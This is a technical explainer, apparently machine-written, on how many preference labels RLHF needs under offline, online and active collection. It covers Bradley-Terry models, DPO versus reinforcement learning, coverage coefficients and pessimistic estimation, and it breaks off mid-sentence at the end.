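# How Many Preference Labels Does RLHF Need? Theory of Offline, Online and Active Collection

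## What is being counted when a model learns from comparisons?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on judgements about which of two answers is better. Before RLHF, the model learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text, and then, in supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate good answers that people have written. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that people often find it much easier to compare two candidate answers than to write an ideal one from scratch.

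InstructGPT was an early and influential use of RLHF. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, trained it from OpenAI's language model GPT-3. Their evaluators preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. The comparisons used for training take time and money to gather. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, collected about 162,000 of them at Anthropic. Theorists have proved many results about how many comparisons a developer needs and how far better collection methods lower that number. Their answers vary widely, partly because theorists count different things.

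### From a label to a trained model

A label is one recorded judgement of which of two responses to a prompt is better. Liu, Shi and Sun take an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's reactions to several language models. The prompt asks who the president of South Africa is. One response names Jacob Zuma, and the other names Cyril Ramaphosa and warns that the information may be out of date. The person preferred the second response, and the label records only that preference, without a score or a reason.

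To learn from such records, theorists assume that each response y to a prompt x has a reward r(x, y), a number that nobody observes directly. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, ties rewards to labels:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of winning. A difference of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance, a difference of 5 gives 99.3%, and a difference of 6 gives 99.8%. Only differences enter the formula, so adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt does not change these probabilities, and no number of labels can reveal that amount. The curve flattens as the difference grows, which makes a difference of 5 hard to tell from a difference of 6. This flattening is why many theoretical bounds contain a factor exponential in R_max, the largest possible reward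 difference.

The next step is to fit a reward model by maximum likelihood, which means finding the reward function that makes the recorded labels most probable. This function minimises the sum of −log σ(r(x, y₊) − r(x, y₋)) over all labels, where y₊ is the preferred response and y₋ is the other. If the reward is a weighted sum of d features of the prompt and response, this is logistic regression on the difference between the two responses' features. In practice, developers take a pre-trained language model and replace its output layer with one that produces a single number. The features are then the model's internal representation, and d is large. Liu and colleagues list 4,096 for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model and 12,288 for GPT-3.

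The Bradley-Terry formula is a strong assumption. It gives every annotator the same reward function and excludes circular preferences, which no reward function can represent. Bai and colleagues found some support for it when their reward models, trained on helpfulness labels alone, predicted quite accurately how often crowdworkers would prefer one response to another. But these are average rates, and individuals can still disagree a lot. In the same project, Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers on only about 63% of labels.

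With a reward model in hand, the developer trains the policy. A policy is the rule that gives each response a probability for each prompt; here it is the language model itself. The usual objective is

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β · E[KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x))]

The first term is the average reward of the policy's responses. In the second term, π_ref is the reference model, normally the model before preference training, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(π/π_ref) over responses from π. The weight β sets how strongly the objective penalizes moving away from the reference model. Developers include this penalty because the fitted reward is reliable only near the responses that people compared.

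This objective has an exact solution. For a single prompt, a little algebra turns J(π) into β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π_r), where

π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

and Z(x) is the sum that makes the probabilities add to one. A KL divergence is never negative and vanishes only when the two distributions match, so π_r is the best policy. Any other policy falls short of it by exactly β · KL(π ‖ π_r).

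Z(x) runs over every possible response, and computing it for a language model is hopeless. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to avoid it. Solving the formula above for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π_r(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

The last term is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula. What is left expresses the probability of a label through the policy alone, and the developer can fit the policy directly by minimising, summed over the labels,

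−log σ( β log[π(y₊|x)/π_ref(y₊|x)] − β log[π(y₋|x)/π_ref(y₋|x)] )

This is the loss of direct preference optimisation, or DPO. It needs no separate reward model and no sampling during training.

### Two answers, one of them rare

Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers. The reference model gives answer A with probability 0.999 and answer B with probability 0.001, and people prefer B to A in 60% of comparisons. Under the Bradley-Terry model, B's reward is higher than A's by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405.

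If people prefer B to A 60% of the time, the majority of n independent labels will point the wrong way only when B's share falls at least 0.1 below its expected value of 0.6. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits the chance that an average of independent outcomes strays far from its expected value, puts the probability of this at no more than exp(−2n · 0.1²). Setting this bound to 5% gives n = ln(20)/0.02, or about 150 labels. If people preferred B only 51% of the time, the margin would be 0.01 instead of 0.1, and the number would rise to about 15,000 because it grows with the inverse square of the margin.

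These numbers are upper limits. The two-sided version of the inequality in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026), which guards against errors in both directions, raises them to about 184 and 18,400. A normal approximation suggests that 65 and 6,800 would be enough. These factors of two or three are small compared with the factor of a hundred that comes from the margin.

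How the learner obtains its comparisons has a far larger effect. If it draws two answers from the reference model and sends them to an annotator, the pair contains one A and one B with probability 2 × 0.001 × 0.999, or about 1 in 500. It must therefore collect about 75,000 labels to get 150 useful ones. Nearly all the rest compare A with itself. Such a pair adds log 2 to the DPO loss whatever the policy is, so it has no effect on training.

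How much finding B matters depends on β. The formula for the best policy gives B a probability of 0.15% when β is 1, barely above its initial probability, 5.5% when β is 0.1, and 77% when β is 0.05. Bai and colleagues set β to 0.001 and remarked that the penalty might be unnecessary. At that value, the best policy would produce B almost every time.

The example is too easy in one respect. A real prompt has an enormous number of rare answers, most of them worse than the common one, and the learner does not know in advance which of them to use the 150 labels on.

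### One action or many tokens

The example treats a whole answer as a single choice, and so does most of the theory. In a contextual bandit, a learner sees a context, takes one action and gets feedback on that action only. RLHF fits this description if the prompt is the context and the complete response is the action. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) justify this simplification in *The Importance of Online Data* by noting that writing a response is deterministic apart from the model's own choices, because the next state is the text so far plus the new token (a word or a piece of one).

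The alternative is to treat each token as an action. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) does this, with the prompt as the first state and the response as the path formed by the token choices. A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and its KL penalty is the sum of the penalties at each token, so a policy has the same value of J in both views.

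With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 possible responses of 100 tokens. Each response is an action, so a bound that grows with the number of actions is useless. To be informative, a bound has to depend on something smaller, commonly the feature dimension d, the logarithm of the number of candidate policies, or a coverage coefficient, which measures how well the data source represents the responses that matter.

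### Who decides what gets compared

In offline collection, the developer gathers every label before training, on responses from a fixed source. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) defines it as a setting where prompts, responses and labels arrive independently and the fitted model has no influence on them. The two-answer example requires 75,000 labels when collection is offline and the responses come from the reference model.

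On-policy collection is the simplest way to let the model influence the data. The learner fits a policy to the labels it has, samples responses from that policy, gets labels for them and fits again. The penalty always refers to the original reference model. Xie and colleagues call this passive exploration because nothing in the procedure pushes the model toward new responses. In the example, a policy that still gives B one time in a thousand will produce useful pairs no faster than before.

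In deliberate exploration, the learner changes how it samples to try responses whose value is uncertain. It often does this through optimism, which means acting as if rewards were as high as the data plausibly allow.

In active querying, the learner chooses which comparisons to have labelled, or whether to request a label at all. Liu and colleagues treat this as a problem of experimental design. In a linear reward model, the information in one comparison is p(1 − p) times the outer product of the feature difference with itself, where p is the probability that the first response wins. For a 60/40 comparison, p(1 − p) is 0.24, close to its maximum of 0.25. Comparing A with itself provides no information because the feature difference is zero, so the learner can skip that label without losing anything.

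Hybrid collection starts from an existing preference dataset and adds fresh labels. Song and colleagues use "hybrid" differently, for an algorithm that combines old labels with fresh *unlabelled* responses and so adds no labels.

### Two meanings of "online"

The word "online" causes a similar but more serious confusion, because papers with "online" in the title can be about quite different things. Song and colleagues use the word for the standard pipeline, in which the developer fits a reward model once to a fixed dataset of human judgements, then trains the policy on fresh responses that the reward model scores. The developer can continue this training for as long as they like without collecting more labels.

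Xie and colleagues use "online feedback" to mean new labels. In each round, the current policy produces two responses to a prompt, an annotator compares them, and the comparison is added to the dataset before the next update. The learner can therefore discover that its reward estimate for B was wrong, which it could not do by only querying an old reward model, however many times it sampled B.

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic used both kinds of sampling. They trained policies against fixed reward models on 137,000 prompts from their dataset and another 369,000 written by a language model, none of which required a new label. Separately, they gave crowdworkers updated models roughly once a week for about five weeks and collected 22,000 new comparisons. They called this procedure "online" but acknowledged that the term was unconventional, since they trained a new model at each step instead of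 continuing to train the old one.

Practitioners also use "on-policy" loosely. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), preference data counts as on-policy if it comes from the current family of models, whereas in the theorems it must come from the current model itself.

### Labels, responses, rounds and computation

Most theorems in this field bound the number of labels. A developer also pays for generating responses, for every round of retraining and for the computation inside each round, and a method can save on one of these while spending heavily on another. The two-answer example shows how far labels and responses can come apart:

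| Way of obtaining 150 comparisons of A with B | Labels | Responses generated |
|---|---|---|
| Sample pairs from the reference model and label all of them | about 75,000 | about 150,000 |
| Sample the same pairs and label only those whose answers differ | 150 | about 150,000 |
| Start with both answers in hand and ask about them repeatedly | 150 | 2 |

The second row is an extreme case of a general technique. *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) describes methods that reduce human labelling by collecting responses separately from labels. The technique works well as long as responses are easy to generate.

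The number of training rounds is a separate count from the number of labels, although the two are equal in the protocol of Xie and colleagues, which updates the policy after every label. Under that protocol, Anthropic's 22,000 online comparisons would have required 22,000 retrainings, but the team used about five. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) collects a large batch of labels between updates because updating a language model is expensive. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) notes that collecting labels online also costs more than collecting them offline, because the developer must gather customised data in the middle of training.

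A bound on the number of labels can be correct even if the algorithm it applies to requires too much computation to run, and many theoretical results are unusable for this reason. Xie and colleagues observe that the most powerful exploration methods in reinforcement learning theory are computationally intractable in general.

AI judges change these relative prices. The same textbook reports that many teams new to RLHF skip human data and use AI feedback or ready-made reward models. If the judge is about as large as the model in training, a label costs roughly as much as a response, and a method that samples 150,000 responses to save 75,000 labels is less attractive. But a judge can also be expensive. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) describes training Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, to write plans for research experiments,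 with the larger Claude Opus 4.5 as an expert that could spend up to 32,000 tokens reasoning before its verdict. The expert gave written criticism and a score rather than a comparison, but the same cost trade-off applies, and the study still counts expert samples as the scarce resource.

Hoeffding's calculation also assumes independent labels. A deterministic judge that labels the same pair 150 times gives the same answer each time, so the 150 labels provide only as much evidence as one. If the judge has a bias that people lack, collecting more labels only makes the estimate of the judge's preference more precise.

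### Final error and regret

One standard for success is final error, which requires the trained policy's value J to be within ε of the best possible with high probability. The label complexity is the number of labels needed to meet this standard.

The meaning of ε depends on β. With no penalty, a policy that always answers A in the two-answer example falls short by 0.405. At β = 0.05 the untrained reference model falls short by 0.073, and at β = 0.1 by only 0.005. A developer who asks for ε = 0.01 at β = 0.1 needs no labels, because the reference model already meets the standard.

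The other standard is cumulative regret, the total shortfall over all rounds of learning, including every poor response the learner tries along the way. In the example without a penalty, suppose each round's regret is the average shortfall of the two answers shown. A learner that compares A with B for 150 rounds and then switches to B adds about 0.2 in each of those rounds, or about 30 in total. A learner that never tries B adds 0.4 every round, so its regret grows without limit.

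Chen and colleagues show how to turn a regret bound into a bound on final error. If the expected regret over K rounds is at most C√K, then a policy chosen at random from the K policies has an expected shortfall of at most C/√K. By Markov's inequality, which limits how often a non-negative quantity can greatly exceed its average, the shortfall is at most C/(δ√K) with probability 1 − δ. Reaching error ε therefore takes C²/(δ²ε²) rounds. At 95% confidence, 1/δ² is 400, a factor that notation like O(1/ε²) hides.

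The conversion does not work in reverse. A learner that keeps comparing A with B will quickly identify B as better, but its regret will still grow in proportion to time because half of what it shows is A. This hardly matters with hired annotators, since a poor response costs no more to label than a good one, and final error is the natural measure. Regret is the better measure for a product that collects comparisons from its own users, who have to read the poor responses.

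## When is a fixed preference dataset enough?

The two-answer example needs 75,000 offline labels because only about one random pair in 500 compares A with B. Coverage coefficients quantify this problem. Most measure how much more often a policy of interest gives a response than the data source does. Theorists use several versions, some of which don't apply to language models.

### Four measures of coverage

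Let μ(y|x) be the probability that the data source gives response y to prompt x. In the simplest case, the source is the reference model.

Global coverage requires π(y|x)/μ(y|x) ≤ C for every policy, prompt and response. For each response y, some policy always gives y, so μ must give every response a probability of at least 1/C. Because these probabilities add to one, there can be at most C possible responses per prompt. In the two-answer example, C is 1,000. There are 10^470 possible responses of 100 tokens, so C is at least 10^470 for any data source. Song and colleagues showed that DPO needs this kind of coverage.

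They also define a local version, which only considers policies within a chosen KL divergence of the reference model. In the example, the best policy at β = 0.1 has a divergence of about 0.17 and gives B about 55 times as often as the reference model. A policy that always answers B has a divergence of 6.9 and a ratio of 1,000. But a small divergence does not guarantee a small ratio. If a policy gives a response with probability 0.001 and the reference model gives it with probability 10^−100, that response adds about 0.22 to the divergence but has a ratio of 10^97.

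Single-policy coverage looks at one policy π*, usually the best one, and ignores the rest. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, use two forms of it:

C*_∞ = max over x, y of π*(y|x)/μ(y|x)

C* = E_x [ Σ_y π*(y|x)² / μ(y|x) ]

C* is the average ratio over the responses π* gives, so it is never larger than C*_∞. For the best policy at β = 0.1, C*_∞ is about 55 and C* is 3.9. Suppose there is also a terrible third answer, which the reference model gives one time in a billion. The global coefficient rises to a billion, but the single-policy coefficients of "always answer B" stay at about 1,000.

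If the reward is linear, r(x, y) = ⟨θ, φ(x, y)⟩ for a known feature vector φ, coverage can depend on features instead of individual responses. Let Σ_D be the average, over all compared pairs, of the outer product of the feature difference with itself. The coefficient is

Λ = ‖E_x[φ(x, π*(x))] − v‖, measured in the norm of Σ_D^(−1)

Here v is a baseline feature vector, which the formula needs because labels only provide information about differences in reward. Λ is large when π* differs from the baseline in a direction in which the compared responses rarely differ. In the two-answer example, if A has feature 0, B has feature 1, and A is the baseline, then Σ_D is 1/500 and Λ² is 500. Multiplying 500 by 150 gives 75,000 labels, as before.

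### Why acting on the best estimate can fail

The feature version comes from Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*. They assume the Bradley-Terry model and a linear reward with fixed features. If Σ_D is invertible, the maximum-likelihood estimate θ̂ satisfies, with probability 1 − δ,

‖θ̂ − θ‖ in the norm of Σ_D ≤ c · κ · √((d + log(1/δ))/n), where κ = 2 + e^(R_max) + e^(−R_max)

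and c is an unspecified constant. The proof compares two quantities. The loss curves upward around the true θ at a rate of at least 1/κ, because 1/κ is the smallest value that p(1 − p) can take. Random labels tilt the loss at the true θ by an amount of order √(d/n). The minimum therefore cannot lie further away than the tilt divided by the curvature.

This guarantee is weaker than it looks, because the norm gives little weight to directions that the data rarely explored. The estimate can be badly wrong in those directions and still satisfy the bound. Zhu and colleagues built a problem with one prompt and four responses in which this ruins the policy. Leaving out a feature that is zero for all four, it looks like this:

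| Response | Features | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| y₁ | (1, 1) | −0.9 |
| y₂ | (1, 0) | −1 |
| y₃ | (0, 0) | 0 |
| y₄ | (0, 1) | 0.1 |

All but one of the dataset's n labels compare y₁ with y₂. The remaining label compares y₂ with y₃, and y₂ has a 27% chance of winning although it is worse. If it wins, the estimated weight on the first feature is positive instead of −1, and y₁ and y₂ appear to be the best responses. A greedy learner then picks one of them and loses at least 1 compared with y₄. More comparisons of y₁ with y₂ don't help, since they only improve the estimate of the second weight. The expected shortfall is at least 0.1 for every n above 1.

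### Why pessimism works

Pessimism means choosing the policy that is best under the lowest reward estimates consistent with the data. Zhu and colleagues give each policy the score

Ĵ(π) = estimated reward relative to v − (coverage coefficient of π) × (error radius)

where the error radius is the right-hand side of the bound on θ̂. The learner picks the policy with the highest score.

In the four-response problem, with y₃ as the baseline, the feature difference between y₄ and y₃ is (0, 1). This is the same as the difference between y₁ and y₂, which the dataset compares n − 1 times, so the data cover y₄ almost perfectly even though it never appears in them. With 10,000 labels, the standard error of y₄'s advantage over y₃ is about 0.02, so its lowest plausible reward is still above zero. The reward of y₁ depends on the first weight, and one label is too few to rule out a value of −1, so the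 pessimistic learner picks y₄.

The general proof is short. Let J(π) be the true value of a policy relative to the baseline, and let π̂ be the policy with the highest pessimistic score. Its shortfall splits into three parts:

J(π*) − J(π̂) = [J(π*) − Ĵ(π*)] + [Ĵ(π*) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)]

The middle bracket is at most zero because π̂ has the highest score. The last bracket is at most zero because, with probability 1 − δ, every score is a lower bound on the true value. The remaining bracket, the gap between the true value and the score of π*, is at most twice the error radius times the coverage coefficient of π*, so the bound does not depend on the coverage of any other policy.

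A greedy learner maximises the plain estimate, so its last bracket is the amount by which the estimate exceeds the true value of π̂. The learner chose π̂ partly because the estimate was high, and nothing ensures that the data cover π̂.

Pessimism therefore needs on the order of κ²(d + log(1/δ))Λ²/ε² labels. Zhu and colleagues also proved a lower bound of order Λ√(d/n) on the error of any method, which matches pessimism's upper bound in d, Λ and n. The hard cases in their proof have small rewards, so they do not show whether the factor κ² is necessary. Barla and colleagues mention a conjecture that some exponential dependence on R_max is unavoidable offline.

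For a language model with 4,096 features, the formula gives about 11 million labels if R_max is 1 and about nine billion if it is 5, assuming perfect coverage (Λ = 1), 95% confidence and ε = 0.1, and leaving out the unspecified constant. Anthropic's dataset had about 162,000 labels. The formula gives a worst-case figure, and Zhu and colleagues suggest that the features of meaningful responses usually lie near a surface of much lower dimension.

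The theorem also assumes that training changes only the reward model's last layer, whereas InstructGPT's developers could train the whole network. For nonlinear rewards, Zhu and colleagues obtained an error bound with a term that does not shrink with more labels, and they left removing it as an open problem.

### Other reward models and longer tasks

*Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) extended the guarantee to general classes of reward function. Its algorithm, FREEHAND, keeps every reward function in the class that fits the labels almost as well as the best one. It then scores each policy by its worst performance relative to a baseline under any of those functions, and returns the policy with the highest score.

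The matching coverage coefficient is the largest value, over all reward functions r in the class, of

(average amount by which r underrates π* relative to the baseline) / (root-mean-square error of r on the compared pairs)

The coefficient is large if some reward function fits the data well and is still wrong about π*. With linear rewards, it is no larger than Λ, up to a technical change in how the denominator averages over the data. With the data source as the baseline, it is at most the square root of the largest probability ratio, and the learned policy is, with high probability, no worse than the data source. The number of labels is of order κ²/ε² times the squared coefficient times a measure of the size of the reward class, which is roughly d for linear rewards. FREEHAND's final step is computationally hard in general.

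Zhan and colleagues also studied tasks with several steps, in which people compare whole trajectories (complete sequences of states and actions). Standard offline reinforcement learning, where the learner sees a reward at each step, needs only per-step coverage, which means that the data must contain each state and action that the target policy uses. Whole-trajectory coverage is far more demanding. If the target policy is twice as likely as the data source to make each of 100 choices, the ratio of their probabilities can be 2 at each step while it is 2^100, or about 10^30, for the whole trajectory. Zhan and colleagues proved that per-step coverage is not sufficient for preference data, even if the true reward is a sum over steps. For some data sources, the error stays above a constant no matter how many labels the learner has.

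For example, suppose a task has two moves, each left or right, and the source always plays either left-right or right-left. Each move appears half the time at each step. But if left is better than right by the same amount at both steps, or worse by the same amount at both, the two sequences are equally good and every comparison is a coin toss. The learner therefore cannot tell from the labels whether to play left-left or right-right.

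Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, reached a more favourable result under different assumptions. They assume that the data come from a policy that chooses each action from the current state alone, which excludes the source in the left-right case. They also assume that the reward adds up over steps, and that the function classes contain the true reward and are rich enough for dynamic programming. Per-step coverage of the best policy is then enough, and the error is of order H²√(C/n) for H steps and per-step coefficient C, "up to preference-model constants". These constants probably include a factor like κ. With up to one unit of reward per step, R_max can be as large as H, so the factor could be exponential in H.

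The amount of data needed also depends on what is assumed about rewards. Ren and Xie proved that an offline learner may need on the order of 2^H trajectories if a trajectory succeeds only when every step succeeds and the label records only the final outcome. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still assumes whole-trajectory coverage and treats it as essential.

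This disagreement doesn't matter for language models. The state is the entire text so far, so the last state and the last token together make up the complete response. Per-step coverage is therefore the same as coverage of whole responses. Ren and Xie's result helps in tasks where many trajectories pass through the same states, such as games.

For tasks in which every response is either right or wrong, the exact condition is known. Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, assume that the reference model is right with probability at least p > 0 on almost every prompt. The learner sees k responses to each training prompt, each marked right or wrong without error, and later has to pick a right one from k new responses. They proved that a finite dataset is enough for this exactly when the "alignment dimension" of the reward class is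 finite. This dimension is the largest number of response pairs for which the class allows every combination of winners, with one right and one wrong response in each pair. The condition p > 0 is a weak form of coverage, but k must be about ln(1/ε)/p for a right response to appear with probability 1 − ε. If B were the only right answer in the two-answer example, a 95% chance of seeing it would take about 3,000 responses per prompt.

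### Faster learning when one answer is clearly best

All the preference-label counts above grow with 1/ε² because they have to hold for the worst problem in a class. In *On the Exponential Convergence for Offline RLHF with Pairwise Comparisons*, Chen and Tan (2024) instead study how quickly the error falls on one fixed problem. They assume linear rewards, finitely many prompts and responses, and a single best response to each prompt.

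A fixed preference dataset is enough only if the feature difference between any two responses to a prompt is a weighted sum of feature differences in the dataset. Otherwise, two different reward functions can produce identical labels, and no algorithm can find the best responses under both.

If the condition holds, their algorithm RL-LOW estimates each reward difference from such a weighted sum. It converts the observed win rates into log-odds and chooses the weights that minimise a proxy for the variance. For large enough n, the expected error is at most exp(−n/(c·h)). The hardness h is the largest value of variance/Δ² over all suboptimal responses, where Δ is the difference in reward between the best response and the suboptimal one. Chen and Tan also proved a lower bound of the same form, so no algorithm can improve on h in general.

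The two-answer example behaves this way. Its hardness is about 3,000, and Hoeffding's inequality bounds the chance of picking A by roughly exp(−n/25,000). The bound is 5% at 75,000 labels and 0.25% at 150,000.

The improvement requires one answer to be clearly best. If two paraphrases of the best answer differ in reward by 0.001, the factor 1/Δ² is a million, and the exponential bound is useless until n is very large. Choosing the worse paraphrase loses only 0.001 in reward, so the 1/√n bound, which RL-LOW also satisfies, is more informative. The constant c also depends on the reward range.

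### Pessimism for real language models

Zhu and colleagues regard the usual KL penalty as a rough form of pessimism because it keeps the policy near responses that the data cover. PET, the method in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, makes the reward model pessimistic instead. It starts from an ordinary reward model, repeatedly samples several responses to a prompt, and keeps the one with the highest reward. Training then lowers the reward of the selected responses relative to responses from a reference policy, while still requiring the model to predict the recorded labels. Responses that scored well only because of an error in the reward model lose their advantage, since no label supports their high reward.

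The experiments used a model with one billion parameters to summarise posts, and a larger language model judged its summaries against human ones. The policies, trained with the standard reinforcement learning algorithm PPO, had these win rates:

| Reward model | With KL penalty | Without KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 7.2% |
| PET | 36.0% | 40.8% |

PET prevented a collapse without the penalty, but it beat the ordinary method with a penalty by only 0.6 percentage points. The difference was larger on a task of writing positive film reviews, where PET scored 98.3% and the ordinary method 91.8%. PET's theorem guarantees performance comparable to any covered policy that samples several responses and keeps the best, but it does not apply to the PPO policies in the table.

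Barla and colleagues added pessimism to DPO for datasets whose source is unknown. This is common. For example, UltraFeedback, a popular preference dataset, contains responses from proprietary models such as GPT-4, whose probabilities outsiders cannot compute. Their method, PEPO, splits the dataset into L parts and trains one DPO-style model on each. For each response, it then takes the lowest of the models' adjusted probabilities, which favours responses that are likely under all the models.

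Their theorem needs only single-policy coverage. For N labels, |X| prompts and |A| possible responses, the error is of order √(C* e^(R_max) |X||A|²/N). The KL penalty gives a second bound that shrinks as 1/(βN). The factor |A|² makes both bounds uninformative for language models. The theorem also requires the number of models, L, to be at least 3.5 · log(|X||A|²/δ), or about 7,600 for a single prompt with 10^470 possible responses.

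In the experiments, PEPO needed only two or three models. DPO's win rate against the initial model rose for a few epochs and then dropped, while PEPO's rose and then stayed level. On Llama-3-8B, PEPO won 76.1% of comparisons at its best epoch, and χPO, an earlier pessimistic variant of DPO, won 70.7% at its best. The theorem covers only small finite problems, so it explains little of this success. Barla and colleagues call extending it to larger problems the most important open question.

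### Which conditions can a developer check?

A fixed dataset provably suffices for learning a near-optimal policy if it is large enough and the first four conditions below all hold. The last condition makes learning faster.

- The preference model is correct, and the reward class contains the true reward. Held-out labels can refute this assumption but cannot confirm it, especially for responses unlike those in the dataset.
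- The data cover at least one near-optimal policy. If the features are fixed, a developer can compute Λ for any specific policy before paying for a single label. In the two-answer example, this amounts to counting how many pairs contain both answers. Coverage based on probability ratios also requires the source's probabilities, which are unavailable for responses from proprietary models. In both cases the best policy is unknown, so the developer can only check candidates.
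- The learner is pessimistic. This is a design choice, but the exact calculation is practical only for simple reward models. For neural networks, the developer can get fresh labels on the trained policy's responses and see whether its estimated reward holds up.
- The reward range is moderate. Repeated labels of the same pair reveal its win rate and hence its reward difference. If every annotator agrees, the difference is large, but the labels put no upper limit on it.
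- One response to each prompt is better than all others by a clear margin. A developer can estimate the margin between responses in the dataset, but cannot rule out an unseen response that is almost as good or better.

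## Why can DPO and reinforcement learning need different data from the same labels?

DPO and reinforcement learning can start from the same labels and optimize the same objective J, but only reinforcement learning samples new, unlabelled responses during training. Song and colleagues proved that DPO needs better coverage than reinforcement learning does.

DPO and reinforcement learning can need different data because they apply the KL penalty to different responses. Reinforcement learning estimates the penalty on responses sampled from the current policy, so it covers whatever the policy has started to generate. DPO builds the penalty into a loss computed only on responses in the dataset.

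### A perfect fit and a bad policy

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. The reference model gives y₁ half the time, y₂ half the time, and never y₃, so every label compares y₁ with y₂. Suppose also that y₁ and y₂ are equally good and β is 0.1. The best policy is then the reference model.

Now take a policy that gives y₁ and y₂ each 45.2% of the time and y₃ the remaining 9.5%. DPO's loss depends only on the ratio of π(y₁) to π(y₂), which is still one, so this policy fits the labels as well as the best policy does. But the reference model never gives y₃, so the policy's KL divergence from it is infinite and J is minus infinity.

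Song and colleagues proved this assuming that DPO's implied rewards match the true rewards with a mean squared error of at most ε on the reference model's responses. This assumption is generous because labels only reveal differences in reward. In the example, the implied rewards of y₁ and y₂ are both 0.01 too low. For any ε above zero, a policy can meet the condition and still give y₃ with probability 1 − exp(−√ε/β). The loss alone is a weaker constraint, since a policy that gives y₃ 99% of the time also fits perfectly if it splits the other 1% evenly between y₁ and y₂.

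Reinforcement learning avoids this because its best policy multiplies the reference probability by exp(r̂/β), where r̂ is the learned reward. The reference probability of y₃ is zero, so the product is zero for any finite reward.

The proof shows that bad policies can fit the labels, but not that training will find one. Song and colleagues tested this on a toy problem with 500 unrelated responses, only half of them labelled. DPO raised the average probability of the unlabelled half, although the labels gave no information about those responses' rewards. In another test, 100 responses shared 16 features, and DPO and reinforcement learning both correctly raised the probability of the best response, although no label included it. Moving probability to unseen responses can therefore help or harm, depending on how well the model generalises.

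### The two upper bounds

Let ε now be the mean squared error of either method's rewards on the reference model's responses. The guarantees are

DPO: J(π*) − J(π_DPO) ≤ O(C_glo · √ε)

Reinforcement learning: J(π*) − J(π_RL) ≤ O(C_KL · √ε)

C_glo is the global coverage coefficient. C_KL is the local coefficient for policies with a KL divergence of at most 2R'/β, where R' is the largest absolute value the learned reward can take. Because ε is proportional to 1/n, the number of labels needed grows with the square of the coefficient.

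Both proofs follow the same steps. Each method returns the policy that is best under its own estimated reward, so the policy's shortfall is at most the average error in the estimated reward difference between a response from π* and one from the learned policy. The labels guarantee a small error only for pairs from the reference model. For pairs with one response from π* and one from the learned policy, the mean squared error can be larger by at most a factor of the coefficient squared.

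The radius 2R'/β comes from a lemma with a short proof. The reference model has no KL penalty, and the trained policy must do at least as well as it under the learned reward:

E_π[r̂] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) ≥ E_ref[r̂]

The two average rewards differ by at most 2R', so the KL divergence is at most 2R'/β.

### How much depends on the assumptions

The reward bound R' is assumed only for reinforcement learning. Song and colleagues acknowledge that reinforcement learning would fail on the same three responses if the reward model could give y₃ an unlimited reward. They defend the assumption on the grounds that developers routinely clip or normalise rewards, while the rewards a DPO policy implies have no equally natural limit. This is a fair description of practice, but it means they are partly comparing a bounded class of rewards with an unbounded one. They also prove that DPO would have the same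 guarantee as reinforcement learning if the developer first discarded every policy with a KL divergence above 2R'/β.

The infinite loss also requires a response that the reference model can never give, but a language model's softmax output layer gives every token, and therefore every string, a nonzero probability. Suppose the reference model gives y₃ with probability 10^−470, the chance of producing a particular 100-token string by picking tokens uniformly at random. The bad policy's KL divergence is then about 103, and its penalty is about 10. This penalty is finite but still disastrous, because a response whose reward is higher by only 6 already wins 99.8% of comparisons.

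The bound for reinforcement learning can be nearly as large. In the two-answer example, R' can be as small as 0.2, which makes the radius about 4 when β is 0.1. A policy within that radius can answer B two-thirds of the time, so C_KL is nearly 700, compared with 1,000 for C_glo. The formula for the best policy gives a tighter limit on the ratio, exp(2R'/β), or about 57 here. But if rewards can differ by 1 and β is 0.05, this limit is 490 million, and the number of labels grows with the square of the limit.

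The separation does not show how valuable new labels are, because both methods use the same fixed dataset. Song and colleagues left new labels to future work. In the three-response example, reinforcement learning does better because it avoids y₃, and it would never give y₃ even if y₃ were an excellent response. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, misread the result as a benefit of exploration, in which reinforcement learning generates its own data and can therefore find good responses that the dataset lacks.

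### Adding unlabelled responses to DPO

Discarding every policy with a large KL divergence is impossible in practice, so Song and colleagues proposed an approximation called HyPO (unrelated to HPO, which adds new labels). HyPO keeps DPO's loss on the labelled pairs and adds a KL penalty estimated on fresh responses from the current policy. It needs no reward model or extra labels.

They tested it in 2024 on TL;DR, a dataset of posts to summarise, with two small Pythia models and GPT-4 as the judge:

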